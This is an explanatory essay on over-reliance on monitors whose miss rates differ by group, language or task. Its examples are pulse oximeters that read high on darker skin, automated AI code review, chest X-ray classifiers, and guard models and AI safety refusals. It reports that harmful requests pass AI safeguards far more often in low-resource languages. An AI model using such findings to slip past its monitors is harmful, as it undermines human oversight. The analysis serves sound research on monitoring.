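# Over-reliance on automated monitors whose error varies by group or task

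## What a monitor is, and how its error can differ by group

A monitor is an instrument or program that reports on a patient or an AI system so that someone can decide whether to step in. Hospitals rely on monitors because nobody can draw blood from every patient every few minutes, and software companies rely on them because AI systems now write more than people have time to read. Every monitor makes mistakes, and some make far more of them for certain groups of people, languages or kinds of task than for others. A person who trusts such a monitor equally in all cases will step in too rarely where it makes the most mistakes.

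A pulse oximeter is a small clip on the finger that estimates oxygen saturation, the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen. Suppose it shows 94% for a COVID-19 patient in intensive care, and the nurse, seeing a safe number, moves on to the next bed. A laboratory test of blood from the patient's artery then shows 86%. Most physicians start to intervene when saturation falls below about 88%, so an accurate reading would normally have brought someone to the bedside. These numbers are invented, but the University of Michigan's *Racially biased oxygen readings could be putting patients at risk* describes physicians who repeatedly saw such disagreements while treating COVID-19 patients.

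A software engineer reviewing a change written by an AI coding agent might skim the code and approve it because another program has already checked it and reported no issues. Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation describes a similar service, in which several AI agents read a proposed change and comment on the lines where they find bugs. If they find none, the service marks the change with a notice that no issues were detected. The service never blocks a change, and Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* says that approval is "still a human call". When the agents miss a bug, the engineer gets the same notice as for clean code.

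The nurse and the engineer are both overseers, people who read a monitor and can intervene. In some systems the overseer is an AI model. A nurse intervenes by turning up the oxygen or calling a doctor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists options for a company that runs an AI system, from logging an event or filtering an output to shutting the system down. It also describes several places to attach a monitor, including the user's requests, the system's outputs and its chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts.

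### Thresholds and kinds of error

To find a monitor's errors, testers compare it with a better measurement of the same thing. They treat this measurement, called the reference standard, as the truth, although it is slower or costs more. For the oximeter, the reference standard is an arterial blood sample. Michael Sjoding, one of the Michigan physicians, says hospitals have moved away from these samples because they are more invasive than a finger clip. A code reviewer has no single reference standard. Testers can use an expert's slow reading of the change, a test that runs the code, or, in the worst case, a failure after release, but each of these also misses some bugs.

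Monitors often produce a number when the overseer needs a yes or no. The threshold is the value at which the monitor or its user switches from "fine" to "act". Anthropic's *Code Review* plugin, for example, scores its confidence in each suspected bug from 0 to 100 and by default posts only those that score at least 80. Lowering the threshold to 60 would show engineers more real bugs and more false alarms, while raising it to 95 would remove most of the false alarms but also hide some real bugs.

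The threshold for reporting a problem can also differ between parts of a codebase. The documentation for Anthropic's larger service suggests that a codebase's owners might tell it to report problems in the scripts folder only when they are near-certain and severe. That may be sensible if the scripts matter little, but it makes an absence of comments weaker evidence of good code in that folder than elsewhere, and an engineer who has never read the instruction file has no way to know this.

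Physicians call it occult hypoxemia when arterial oxygen is dangerously low but the oximeter shows an acceptable value. Counting these misses requires one cut-off for arterial saturation and another for the oximeter reading. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* counts a case when arterial saturation is below 88% and the oximeter shows 92% or more. The Michigan physicians used the same arterial cut-off but looked only at oximeter readings between 92% and 96%. Changing either cut-off changes the count, even with the same patients and device.

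With both cut-offs in place, the two basic error rates are simple fractions:

- miss rate = real problems that the monitor reports as fine ÷ all real problems
- false alarm rate = harmless cases that the monitor reports as a problem ÷ all harmless cases

Statisticians call these the false negative rate and the false positive rate. A nurse with a reassuring reading in front of her wants to know how often such readings are wrong. That rate is the misses divided by all the "fine" reports, whereas the false negative rate is the misses divided by all the real problems. The Michigan comparison measures the rate the nurse wants. This rate is easily mistaken for the false negative rate, but the two can differ enormously, as the worked example below shows.

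Systematic error and random scatter describe a monitor's readings before anyone applies a threshold. Systematic error is the average amount by which the readings are too high or too low, while random scatter pushes single readings both ways and averages out. Suppose staff act on any oximeter reading below 90%, and two patients from different groups both have a true saturation of 87%. If the device reads 1 point too high on average for the first patient's group, it will typically show 88% for that patient, and staff will act. If it reads 4 points too high on average for the second patient's group, it will typically show 91%, and staff will not act.

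A monitor is well calibrated if each reading or score it gives matches what is true on average among the cases that receive it. If a program gives each of 100 code changes a 20% chance of containing a serious bug, it is well calibrated on those changes when about 20 of them contain one. But 80 of the changes might be in a common programming language, with 12 of them containing a serious bug, and the other 20 in a rare language, with 8 containing one. The program would still be well calibrated across all 100 changes, but the true rate would be 15% for the common language and 40% for the rare one, so the score would understate the risk by half for anyone reviewing the rare language.

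### How an overall miss rate hides a gap

The same thing happens with miss rates, where it directly affects whether people get help. Suppose a monitor has to detect 1,000 real problems, 900 in a larger group and 100 in a smaller one.

| | Real problems | Missed | Miss rate | Share of all misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 900 | 45 | 5% | 60% |
| Smaller group | 100 | 30 | 30% | 40% |
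| Both together | 1,000 | 75 | 7.5% | 100% |

A tester who reports only the bottom row will say that this monitor catches more than nine in ten problems. For the smaller group it catches seven in ten, so that group accounts for two fifths of the misses even though it has only a tenth of the problems.

The overall miss rate is an average weighted by each group's share of the real problems: 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%. It therefore depends on the mix of cases as well as on the monitor. In a hospital where the two groups have equal numbers of real problems, the same device would have an overall miss rate of 17.5%. The overall rate can also improve without any improvement for the smaller group. If engineers cut the larger group's miss rate from 5% to 3% and the smaller group's stays at 30%, the overall rate falls to 5.7%, but problems in the smaller group go from six times as likely to be missed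 as those in the larger group to ten times as likely.

An overseer is unlikely to notice the difference in daily work. Suppose the 1,000 problems lie among 10,000 cases, 9,000 in the larger group and 1,000 in the smaller, and the false alarm rate is 10% in both. In the smaller group the monitor then reports 840 cases as fine, and 30 of those reports (3.6%) are wrong. In the larger group 45 of 7,335 (0.6%) are wrong. Because most cases are harmless, someone who worked only with the smaller group would still find "fine" reports correct more than 96% of the time, even though the monitor misses 30% of that group's real problems. To detect the difference, the overseer would have to check "fine" cases against the reference standard and keep careful records over a long period.

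### Over-reliance, omission errors and commission errors

Over-reliance means accepting a monitor's output when it is wrong, either by acting on a false alarm or by failing to act because of a false reassurance. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this behavior from trust, which is a state of mind, and notes that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. For example, a nurse on a night shift may follow an oximeter even though she doubts it.

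Much of the vocabulary comes from aviation and industrial control rooms, where computers had taken over much of the monitoring by the 1990s. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) used the phrase "automation bias" in the subtitle of *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*. They wrote about flight computers that detect and diagnose faults, and named nuclear power plants as a parallel. Bengio and colleagues now use the phrase for people's tendency to rely on automated systems, including AI, without scrutinizing their output enough.

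In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley described three ways people go wrong with automation. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a job without due regard for how this affects the performance of the people still working in it.

Parasuraman and Riley traced disuse largely to false alarms, and blamed designers who set a threshold without considering how common the real problem is. The worked example supports their view. Harmless cases outnumber real problems nine to one, so even a 10% false alarm rate produces 900 false alarms alongside 925 true ones. An overseer who finds that nearly half of all alarms are false may start to ignore them. This makes it tempting to move the threshold so that the monitor raises fewer alarms, but doing so adds misses.

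The names for the two forms of over-reliance also come from research on aviation. *Automation*, Skitka's final report on work for NASA's Ames Research Center, defines an omission error as a failure to notice a problem because an automated aid didn't detect it. A commission error is following an automated directive or warning without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. A nurse who doesn't intervene because the patient's reading is 94% makes an omission error. An engineer who rewrites sound code because the reviewer flagged it, despite a visible passing test, makes a commission error.

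Small design details can lead people to miss problems. Anthropic's review service gives a change the same "neutral" status whether the review found bugs, found none or failed partway through, and only the report's title and details show which happened. An engineer who checks only the status could mistake a failed review for one that found no bugs.

Under Skitka's definitions, a commission error requires contrary evidence that the person has seen or could have looked up, but an omission error does not. The nurse with no arterial result had nothing to contradict the clip's reading, so few people would blame her, although she over-relied on it by the definition above. Telling her to be more vigilant would do little good unless she also had a reason to order the blood test for this particular patient. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that writers on over-reliance often describe it as commission,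 which suits an AI system that gives advice. Omission is the main concern with a monitor that typically fails by reporting that nothing is wrong when something is.

### From unequal error to misses that nobody records

The harm begins with a monitor that misses more cases in one group than in another. Oximeters are the best-documented example. The systematic review *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* concludes that occult hypoxemia, low blood oxygen that the oximeter misses, is likely more common among Black patients than among White patients.

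The overseer then trusts the monitor equally across groups and tasks, even without being prejudiced or lazy, because its output doesn't show where it is less accurate. A pulse oximeter reading of 94% looks the same whoever the patient is, and an automated code reviewer's "no issues detected" notice looks the same for familiar kinds of code as for kinds it reviews poorly.

An overseer who trusts a monitor equally for every group will intervene at different rates if the monitor's error differs by group. The intervention rate is the share of cases in which the overseer steps in, and the gap between groups depends heavily on which cases one counts. Suppose the overseer in the worked example acts on every alarm and on nothing else. She steps in for 18.5% of all cases in the larger group and 16% in the smaller one, a difference that a manager might attribute to chance. Among real problems, she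 steps in for 95% in the larger group and 70% in the smaller. Calculating those last two rates requires the reference standard, because without it nobody knows which cases were real problems.

An overseer who knows where a monitor is weak can check more there. Sjoding was caring for intensive-care patients when he first ran the Michigan comparison, which set oximeter readings beside arterial results for each group, and he says he began to rethink all his management strategies the next day. Most overseers have only the monitor's readings, without a comparison that would show them where it errs. Experiments are needed to establish how readily people defer to monitors in practice.

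Users may never learn how often a monitor misses a problem, because ordinary work leaves few traces of a miss. Anthropic reports that engineers mark less than 1% of its code reviewer's findings as incorrect. That is a good result, though the company's own, but it covers only the comments that the tool posts. Engineers can rate each comment with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and Anthropic uses the ratings to tune the reviewer. They can't rate a bug that the tool overlooked, because it has no comment. The tool reports no findings on 69% of changes under 50 lines, and Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for how many of those changes contained a bug. Hospitals have the same problem wherever staff order arterial tests mainly for patients who look unwell or whose oximeter reads low. A patient whose oximeter reads 94% goes without the test, and the chart records a normal reading.

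## How skin tone changes an oxygen reading and the number of missed cases

A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in blood from the blood's color. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs much more red light than haemoglobin carrying oxygen, which absorbs more near-infrared light. The device's clip therefore shines two lights into the finger, usually red at a wavelength of 660 nanometers and infrared at 940, and a sensor on the other side measures how much of each gets through.

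Skin, bone and the blood in the veins absorb light as well, so the device uses the pulse to single out the arteries. Each heartbeat pushes a little extra blood into the finger's small arteries, and for a moment slightly less light reaches the sensor. At each wavelength the signal has a large steady part (DC) and a small part that rises and falls with the heartbeat (AC). The device divides the pulsing part by the steady part, which largely cancels out differences in brightness, and then divides the red result by the infrared one. Al-Halawani, Charlton and colleagues (2023), in *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy*, call the outcome the "ratio of ratios":

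R = (AC at 660 nm ÷ DC at 660 nm) ÷ (AC at 940 nm ÷ DC at 940 nm)

As blood loses oxygen, the red signal pulses more strongly relative to the infrared one, so a high R means a low saturation.

Manufacturers calibrate pulse oximeters by experiment. In principle, they could calculate oxygen saturation from R, the known absorption of the two forms of haemoglobin, and the ratio of the distances that red and infrared light travel through the finger. But light scatters in tissue, and those distances are hard to measure in a patient. Instead, healthy volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen while researchers draw arterial blood samples and record R with each one. The researchers then fit a curve relating R to the saturation measured in the blood, and the device stores this curve as a look-up table. When the device shows 91%, it has measured an R that corresponded to an arterial saturation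 of about 91% in the volunteers.

Suppose a device calculates its reading as 110 − 25R, an invented formula in which R is the red signal's pulse divided by the infrared signal's, each measured as a percentage of its steady level. If the red pulse is 1.9% and the infrared pulse is 2.5%, R is 0.76 and the device shows 91%. If something lowers the red pulse to 1.75% without any change in the blood, R falls to 0.70 and the reading rises to 92.5%.

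### Where pigment and poor blood flow enter

Melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs both red and infrared light, but more of the red. The traditional view was that this did not affect the oxygen reading. Martin, Johns and colleagues (2024) explain in *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation* that melanin absorbs the same fraction of each light throughout the heartbeat. If it halves the red light, it halves both the pulsing and steady parts of the signal, so dividing one by the other cancels the effect.

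This works only if pigment does nothing but dim the light. A typical red LED emits a band of wavelengths about 30 nanometers wide, and melanin absorbs the shorter ones most. In darker skin, the light that reaches the blood therefore contains relatively more of the longer wavelengths, which oxygen-poor haemoglobin absorbs less strongly. Pigment also affects how light scatters, and so how far it travels. The look-up table is accurate only if the ratio of the distances that red and infrared light travel is the same in everyone, so a table based mostly on light-skinned volunteers could be wrong for other people.

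Putcha, Schichlein and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry*, tested the mechanism on Hampshire pigs, which have both dark and pale skin. Comparing two patches of skin on the same pig rules out differences in illness or circulation between patients as an explanation. Over a wide range of oxygen levels, both the red signal and the oximeter's output changed less with saturation when measured through dark skin. The researchers used their own device, which measures reflected light, so the result supports the mechanism but can't show how large the error is for a finger clip on a human patient.

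A reading that responds too weakly will stay too high as oxygen falls, and laboratory studies in people fit this pattern. In one study of three oximeters that Martin, Johns and colleagues reviewed, the average overestimate in dark-skinned volunteers rose from 0.2 percentage points at arterial saturations of 90–100% to 0.9 points at 80–90%, 2.0 at 70–80% and 3.6 at 60–70%.

Poor blood flow makes the problem worse. According to Al-Halawani and colleagues, the pulsing part makes up only 2% to 5% of the light absorption that the device records. Blood loss, low blood pressure and cold all shrink it, sometimes to nothing, and R then depends on a very faint signal. Dark skin also reduces the light that reaches the sensor. A study of 295 adults in an American emergency department found no difference in an oximeter's average error by skin tone, but the signal was unstable in 32% of dark-skinned patients,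 compared with 11% of those with light or intermediate skin.

### Why a small error causes many misses

An error of a point or two sounds harmless, but it can carry many of the readings near a threshold across it.

The following arithmetic is illustrative. Let the reading equal the patient's true saturation T, plus a systematic error b, plus random scatter that follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The user acts on any reading of 94% or below. The monitor misses a patient with low oxygen whenever the reading comes out above 94, so

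miss rate = 1 − Φ((94 − T − b) ÷ s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than z standard deviations above its mean.

If a patient's true saturation is 91% and the readings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, a device with no systematic error gives a falsely reassuring reading only when random error adds more than 3 points, or 1.2 standard deviations. This happens 11.5% of the time. If the device reads 1.5 points too high on average, an error too small for anyone to notice at the bedside, random error needs to add only more than 1.5 points, or 0.6 standard deviations, and the share of missed cases more than doubles to 27.4%.

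The size of the gap also depends on whether the device tends to read high or low for everyone. The devices in the table below differ only in that tendency, and each reads 1.5 points higher for darker skin than for lighter skin. The true saturation is still 91%, the scatter 2.5 and the threshold 94%.

| Systematic error in lighter skin | Miss rate, lighter skin | Miss rate, darker skin | Difference | Ratio |
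|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points too low | 2.3% | 8.1% | 5.8 points | 3.5 |
| None | 11.5% | 27.4% | 15.9 points | 2.4 |
| 2 points too high | 34.5% | 57.9% | 23.5 points | 1.7 |

The ratio of miss rates between skin-tone groups is largest for a device that tends to read low, even though that device misses few people of any skin tone. The ratio is smallest for a device that tends to read high, which misses the most people with darker skin. Someone comparing devices needs the miss rates themselves as well as their difference or ratio.

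Even with the scatter reduced from 2.5 points to 1.5, a device that reads 1.5 points high still misses 15.9% of cases, about seven times the 2.3% missed by a device with no systematic error.

The same shift makes false alarms rarer. A patient with a true saturation of 96% needs no action. An oximeter with no systematic error shows such a patient at 94% or lower in 21.2% of readings, compared with 8.1% for one that reads 1.5 points high on average. A hospital that counted only false alarms would conclude that its oximeters worked better on darker skin.

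Certification relies on a single error figure, the accuracy root mean square, which in this example equals √(b² + s²), where b is the systematic error and s is the scatter. It rises only from 2.5 to 2.9 when b goes from 0 to 1.5, because s² makes up most of the sum.

### Hospital records and pooled reviews

In December 2020, Sjoding and the other Michigan physicians published a comparison that revived a question small studies had raised decades earlier. When the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, arterial saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of measurements from White patients. In records from 178 other hospitals, the rates were 17.0% for Black patients and 6.2% for White patients.

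These figures depend partly on how many patients in each group have low oxygen, so they are not miss rates and can differ between groups even if the device is equally accurate for both. The physicians also had to use recorded race in place of skin tone, and the two measurements could be up to ten minutes apart, long enough for a sick patient's oxygen to change.

Later work on hospital records had similar weaknesses. Martin, Johns and colleagues found 18 such studies published by March 2023. None measured skin tone, only three named the make of oximeter, and the two measurements were taken up to half an hour apart. The studies used at least five definitions of occult hypoxemia, and only three gave a miss rate.

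One of the largest studies, *Impact of ethnicity on the accuracy of measurements of oxygen saturations* (Bangash, Hodson and colleagues, 2022), compared 16,818 pairs of oximeter and arterial readings from four hospitals in Birmingham, England, with one pair from each hospital stay. Oximeters read a median of 3.8 points too high when arterial saturation was below 90%, and 0.4 points too low when it was 95%. The overestimate was 0.8 points greater in Black patients than in White patients. Among patients whose oximeter reading looked normal, 8.7% of Black patients and 6.1% of White patients had an arterial saturation below 94%. This gap is much narrower than the Michigan one, but the Birmingham study used a higher cut-off for low oxygen, so the two results don't contradict each other.

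Shi, Goodall and colleagues (2022), in *The accuracy of pulse oximetry in measuring oxygen saturation*, reviewed 32 studies and pooled the systematic error from those with the necessary data, which included only eight of the 15 that measured skin pigmentation. Oximeters read 1.11 points too high in people with dark skin (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 1.93) and 1.52 points too high in people recorded as Black or African American (0.95 to 2.09). The pooled error was −0.35 points for light skin and +0.55 for White participants, and both intervals included zero. The evidence for dark skin came from only 221 people. Without the studies at high risk of bias, the estimate fell to 0.87 points and its interval also included zero.

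Shi and colleagues concluded that the overestimate may be small in hospitals. But they left out studies that reported diagnostic accuracy, such as miss rates, and a small average error can still cause many misses. With their pooled errors and scatter (about 1.5 points in both groups), the formula above gives a miss rate of about 1% for light skin and 11% for dark skin when the true saturation is 91% and the threshold is 94%. This too is only an illustration, since the pooled errors average over many devices and saturations.

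### The EXAKT study

Counting missed cases properly requires patients with low oxygen, arterial samples taken at the same moment as the readings, and an objective measure of skin tone. The EXAKT study, reported in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026), had all three. It tested five fingertip oximeters that England's National Health Service had supplied to people with COVID-19 for use at home. The health service told patients to seek medical help if the reading was 94% or lower and to go to an emergency department if it was 92% or lower.

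Between June 2022 and August 2024, the researchers recruited 903 adults on ventilators in 24 intensive care units, deliberately over-representing people with darker skin. The patients already had a tube in an artery for routine blood tests. Just before drawing blood, staff put two of the five oximeters on fingers of the same hand and recorded the readings once they settled. The 5,656 blood samples produced 11,018 pairs of oximeter and blood readings. A separate hospital oximeter, which the researchers did not test, guided each patient's care.

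The researchers measured skin tone with a spectrophotometer, a handheld instrument that records the light a surface reflects, taking four readings from the back of each patient's hand. From these they calculated the individual typology angle, the arctangent of (lightness − 50) ÷ yellowness. Skin with a lightness of 65 and a yellowness of 15 has an angle of 45°, which counts as light, while a lightness of 35 with the same yellowness gives −45°, which counts as dark. The main comparisons were between a typical patient with dark skin (−44°) and one with light skin (46°).

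At any given arterial saturation, all five devices read higher on average for patients with dark skin than for patients with light skin, by 0.6 to 1.5 points depending on the model. The researchers then counted how often a device showed more than 94%, a reading at which the home scheme would not have told anyone to seek help, when arterial saturation was 92% or lower. Across the five models, this miss rate was 1.2% to 26.9% for light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin. The rate for dark skin was 5.3 to 35.3 percentage points higher than the rate for light skin, and 2.3 to 7.1 times as high.

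The differences between models follow the pattern in the table above. Devices that tended to read low missed fewer cases and raised more false alarms, while devices that tended to read high did the opposite. The worst device missed a quarter of low saturations even in light skin, so skin tone accounts for only part of its failure. Its 35-point gap in miss rate is also larger than the illustrative figures can explain, because with a scatter of 2.5 points, a shift of 1.5 points raises the miss rate by at most about 24 points. Its readings probably scattered by less than 2.5 points near the threshold, or shifted by more than 1.5 points when oxygen was low.

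False alarms fell as skin got darker. All five devices read too high at low saturations and too low at high ones, with a crossover point that varied by model. Readings were higher in darker skin, which made them more accurate above the crossover but less accurate below it, where a missed problem matters most. The accuracy root mean square therefore showed no consistent pattern across skin tones. The miss rates reported by Martin, Doidge and colleagues show that these devices were worse at detecting low oxygen in people with darker skin. The researchers reject the simple view that oximeters work worse on darker skin, but they are right only about average accuracy over all readings.

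The EXAKT results also suggest that darker pigment makes readings less informative, as well as shifting them upward. The area under the curve is the chance that a device gives a lower reading to a randomly chosen patient with low oxygen than to one without. This area tended to fall as skin got darker. Adding 1.5 points to every dark-skinned patient's reading would not change the area within that group, because the patients would stay in the same order. The fall is what one would expect if pigment weakens the signal's response to oxygen. A different threshold could reduce missed cases among dark-skinned patients, but it would not make their readings as informative as those of light-skinned patients.

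Occult hypoxemia, which covers the most dangerous cases, also tended to increase with darker skin, but the study's estimates were imprecise because only 95 of the arterial samples were below 88%.

### Studies that found little or no difference

Two earlier prospective studies, each with about 400 patients, disagreed about the effect of skin tone. *A two centre observational study of simultaneous pulse oximetry* (Ebmeier and colleagues, 2018) found no significant systematic error across its intensive-care patients as a whole, but found greater error in patients with darker skin. *A multicentre prospective observational study comparing arterial blood gas values* (Pilcher, Ploen and colleagues, 2020) found no effect of skin tone in Australian and New Zealand hospitals. However, only one of its 400 participants was in the dark-skin group, so it could compare only light skin with medium.

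Nine of the 18 prospective clinical studies that Martin, Johns and colleagues reviewed found no inaccuracy related to skin tone, but several of the nine were unlikely to detect any. A study of 100 critically ill patients with dark skin measured pigment objectively and reported small errors for three oximeters, but most of its arterial saturations were above 95%, where overestimates are smallest. Others had 50 participants or fewer. Two manufacturers, Medtronic and Masimo, analyzed their own laboratory data and found no difference in systematic error by skin tone. Those results deserve some weight because devices clearly differ, but it is unclear how much of the data overlaps with studies already in the review.

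EquiOx, a study of 631 intensive-care patients in San Francisco, complicates the view that oximeters overestimate oxygen in darker skin. The American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025) reports that the median reading was 1.7 points too low overall, and too low in every skin-tone group. After adjustment, the underestimate was 0.5 points smaller in darker skin, a shift in the same direction as in EXAKT but slightly smaller. Although the median was too low, about 20% of the readings were too high, and these were more common in patients with dark skin, low oxygen or poor blood flow.

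### From intensive care to the home

EXAKT's patients were on ventilators, but the health service bought these oximeters for people at home. Critically ill patients often have poor blood flow in their fingers, which makes the skin-tone error worse. The gap in missed cases between skin tones may therefore be smaller among people with mild illness, and the EXAKT figures are a poor guide to how many cases the home scheme missed. The figures also don't apply directly to the more sophisticated oximeters that hospitals use.

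Recruiting healthier people would have created a different problem, because few of them have low oxygen and it is hard to justify putting a tube in someone's artery when they don't need it. Even in intensive care, only 16% of the samples had a saturation of 92% or lower.

Laboratory tests avoid the problem of poor blood flow by having healthy volunteers breathe low-oxygen air under supervision. Martin, Doidge and colleagues cite one such test of 11 fingertip oximeters, in which nine performed worse in the participants with the darkest skin. Critical illness alone is therefore unlikely to explain the EXAKT result. But the test result can't be used to work out how often a reading of 95% is wrong for a person at home.

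The Intensive Care Society's *NIHR pulse oximetry study* (2026), a response to EXAKT, warns of missed low oxygen and delayed care for patients with darker skin, and of unnecessary treatment for patients with lighter skin. EXAKT's results support the warning about missed low oxygen. EXAKT could not test whether care was delayed or unnecessary, because nobody used its readings to treat patients.

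## Why trained classifiers miss more for some groups, languages and tasks

A pulse oximeter's look-up table comes from tests on a small number of volunteers, and it can be wrong for people unlike them. Many newer monitors depend much more heavily on examples. A classifier is a program that learns from labeled examples to sort new cases into categories, such as X-rays with and without a collapsed lung, or harmful and harmless messages. It gives each case a score, and the people who run it choose a threshold. The score depends on which examples the developers collected, how people labeled them, and how much information the input contains about the problem, which can vary by task.

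### Rare findings in small groups

Developers train a classifier by adjusting it to minimize its average error on the training examples, and that average depends mostly on the larger group. If one group supplies 90% of the examples and another supplies 10%, an adjustment that lowers the larger group's error by 1 point improves the average unless it raises the smaller group's error by 9 points or more. Small groups also provide fewer examples to learn from. If a finding appears in one of every 200 X-rays, a set of 15,000 training images will include about 75 examples of it, and about four of those will come from a group that makes up 5% of patients.

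Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues reported in 2021 that models trained on large public collections of chest X-rays more often gave a false "no finding" to women, younger patients, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. They called this error underdiagnosis. Women make up a large share of those collections, so a shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation.

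In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied combinations of a rare finding and a patient group, where examples are scarcest. They trained the same kind of image-recognition network on two chest X-ray collections, VinDr-CXR from Vietnam and MIMIC-CXR from the United States. They used separate images to choose a threshold for each finding, with a common method of balancing misses against false alarms, and then counted how many patients with rare findings scored below the threshold.

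On the 78,946 American test images, the model with ordinary training missed 85.9% of the rare findings overall and 96.0% in the worst-served racial group. The worst-served groups by age, sex and insurance had miss rates of 94.9%, 90.8% and 90.5%. On the Vietnamese images, the model missed 66.5% of rare findings overall and 82.2% in the worst-served age group, but that test set contained only 56 rare findings. Choosing the worst of several small groups also tends to exaggerate the gap, because a small group's miss rate can be high by chance.

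The researchers tried several remedies. If models missed rare cases only because those cases count for little in the average, giving them more weight in training should fix the problem. Weighting each combination of finding and group lowered the miss rate to 47.1% on the Vietnamese images, but no training method brought it below 85% on the American images. Giving four X-rays more weight doesn't give the model more examples to learn from.

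Lowering the thresholds for the rare findings reduced misses more, even though the scores stayed the same. The miss rate fell from 86.6% to 74.1% on the American images and from 47.1% to 26.9% on the Vietnamese ones. Some of the missed patients had therefore scored fairly high, but below the original threshold. The lower thresholds also made more work for radiologists, because the model flagged more rare findings per 100 examinations. That number rose from 6.4 to 19.3 in the American collection and from 4.9 to 38.9 in the Vietnamese one.

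The group figures for the Vietnamese images need caution. After the threshold change, the miss rate was 15.7% for the worst-served sex but 26.9% overall. A worst group's miss rate would normally be at least as high as the overall rate. It was probably lower here because only 49% of the test images had a usable record of the patient's sex, so the comparison left out many patients.

A model can perform worse for groups that are not demographic. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) sorted patients by how likely each finding was before the X-ray. Models performed worse on several findings, including fluid around the lungs, in patients who were already likely to have them.

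### Languages with little training text

Companies that run AI systems often screen messages with a guard model, a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe. Most labeled examples of unsafe text are in English. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), developers now report guard models that cover 17 or 119 languages, but the training data rely substantially on machine translation from English. *CREST* (2025) describes a guard model meant for 100 languages but trained on 13. Its developers grouped similar languages, trained on one or two widely used languages from each group, and relied on the similarity to cover the rest.

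A claim that a monitor covers a language doesn't establish its miss rate in that language. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) measured how eight AI models screened requests without a separate guard model. The models could call a tool that fetches web pages, and the test compared how often they called it for harmful requests and for matched harmless ones. Calling the tool for a harmful request is a miss, and not calling it for a harmless request is roughly a false alarm.

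| Language | Harmful requests let through | Harmless requests without a call | Difference in call rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61.7% | 2.8% | 35.5 points |
| Chinese | 68.1% | 4.0% | 28.0 points |
| Hindi | 83.1% | 3.8% | 13.1 points |
| Igbo | 92.2% | 6.3% | 1.4 points |

The last column is the call rate for harmless requests minus the call rate for harmful ones. In Igbo it is almost zero, so whether a request was harmful made hardly any difference to what the models did. Both kinds of error were also higher in Igbo than in English, which looks more like a loss of information than a shift in one direction. The oximeters had more misses but fewer false alarms for darker skin, as one would expect from readings that shift upward.

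The language gap also varied with the subject. Across ten models, the share of harmful requests about harassment and bullying that got through was 51.2 percentage points higher in four lower-resource languages (those with less text to train on) than in English. For copyright, the gap was only 10.3 points, but the models already let through 88.2% of those requests in English, so there was little room for a larger gap.

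Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) offer a more hopeful account in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They tested three models in 23 languages and found that the models failed to refuse 12.1% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 56.1% in low-resource ones. They also examined the models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. A measure of harmfulness learned from high-resource languages still separated harmful requests from harmless ones in low-resource languages, but the scores were lower overall, so fewer harmful requests reached the range in which the models refuse.

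This resembles the oximeter's systematic error, because scores run too low for some languages. It can also fit the Igbo result, since a model may detect that a request is harmful without changing its behavior. Where scores have only shifted, a separate threshold for each language would catch many of the missed cases. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) recommends separate thresholds because pooled figures hide the gap between languages.

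These studies tested what AI models agree to do, not how well they flag someone else's text. But *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* points out that both tasks require the model to recognize harm in the language of the input. Companies also increasingly use language models as moderators.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analyzed 1.9 million responses in ten languages from 61 configurations of commercial models, and found that 22 were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages, which have little training text. A buyer therefore can't tell which languages a model is weak in from the amount of training text alone, and needs a test of the particular model.

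A monitor that searches for evidence can make errors because it finds too little, as well as because it had too little training. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tested a fact-checking system that searches for evidence before judging a statement. The system's error rates varied more with the language of the statement than with the country it concerned. The researchers suggest that searches in low-resource languages may not find the most relevant pages.

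### Labels that record the wrong thing

More data does not help if the labels are wrong in a consistent way, because a classifier learns to predict the labels. Suppose people label 1,000 harmless posts in each of two dialects and wrongly mark 50 as toxic in the first dialect and 100 in the second. A classifier that learns this pattern perfectly will have a false alarm rate of 5% for the first dialect and 10% for the second. A tester who checks it against the same people's labels will find no errors.

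In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues found that features of African American English correlated with labels for toxicity in widely used collections of labeled tweets. Classifiers trained on these collections were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if its writer was African American. In an experiment, the researchers told people a tweet's probable dialect or its writer's likely race, and this made them less likely to call tweets in African American English offensive. At least some of the original labels thus reflected unfamiliarity with the dialect.

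Here the errors tend to be false alarms, which hurt people when a moderator removes their harmless posts. Wrong labels can also cause misses, as in a hospital risk score that used the cost of care as a stand-in for illness.

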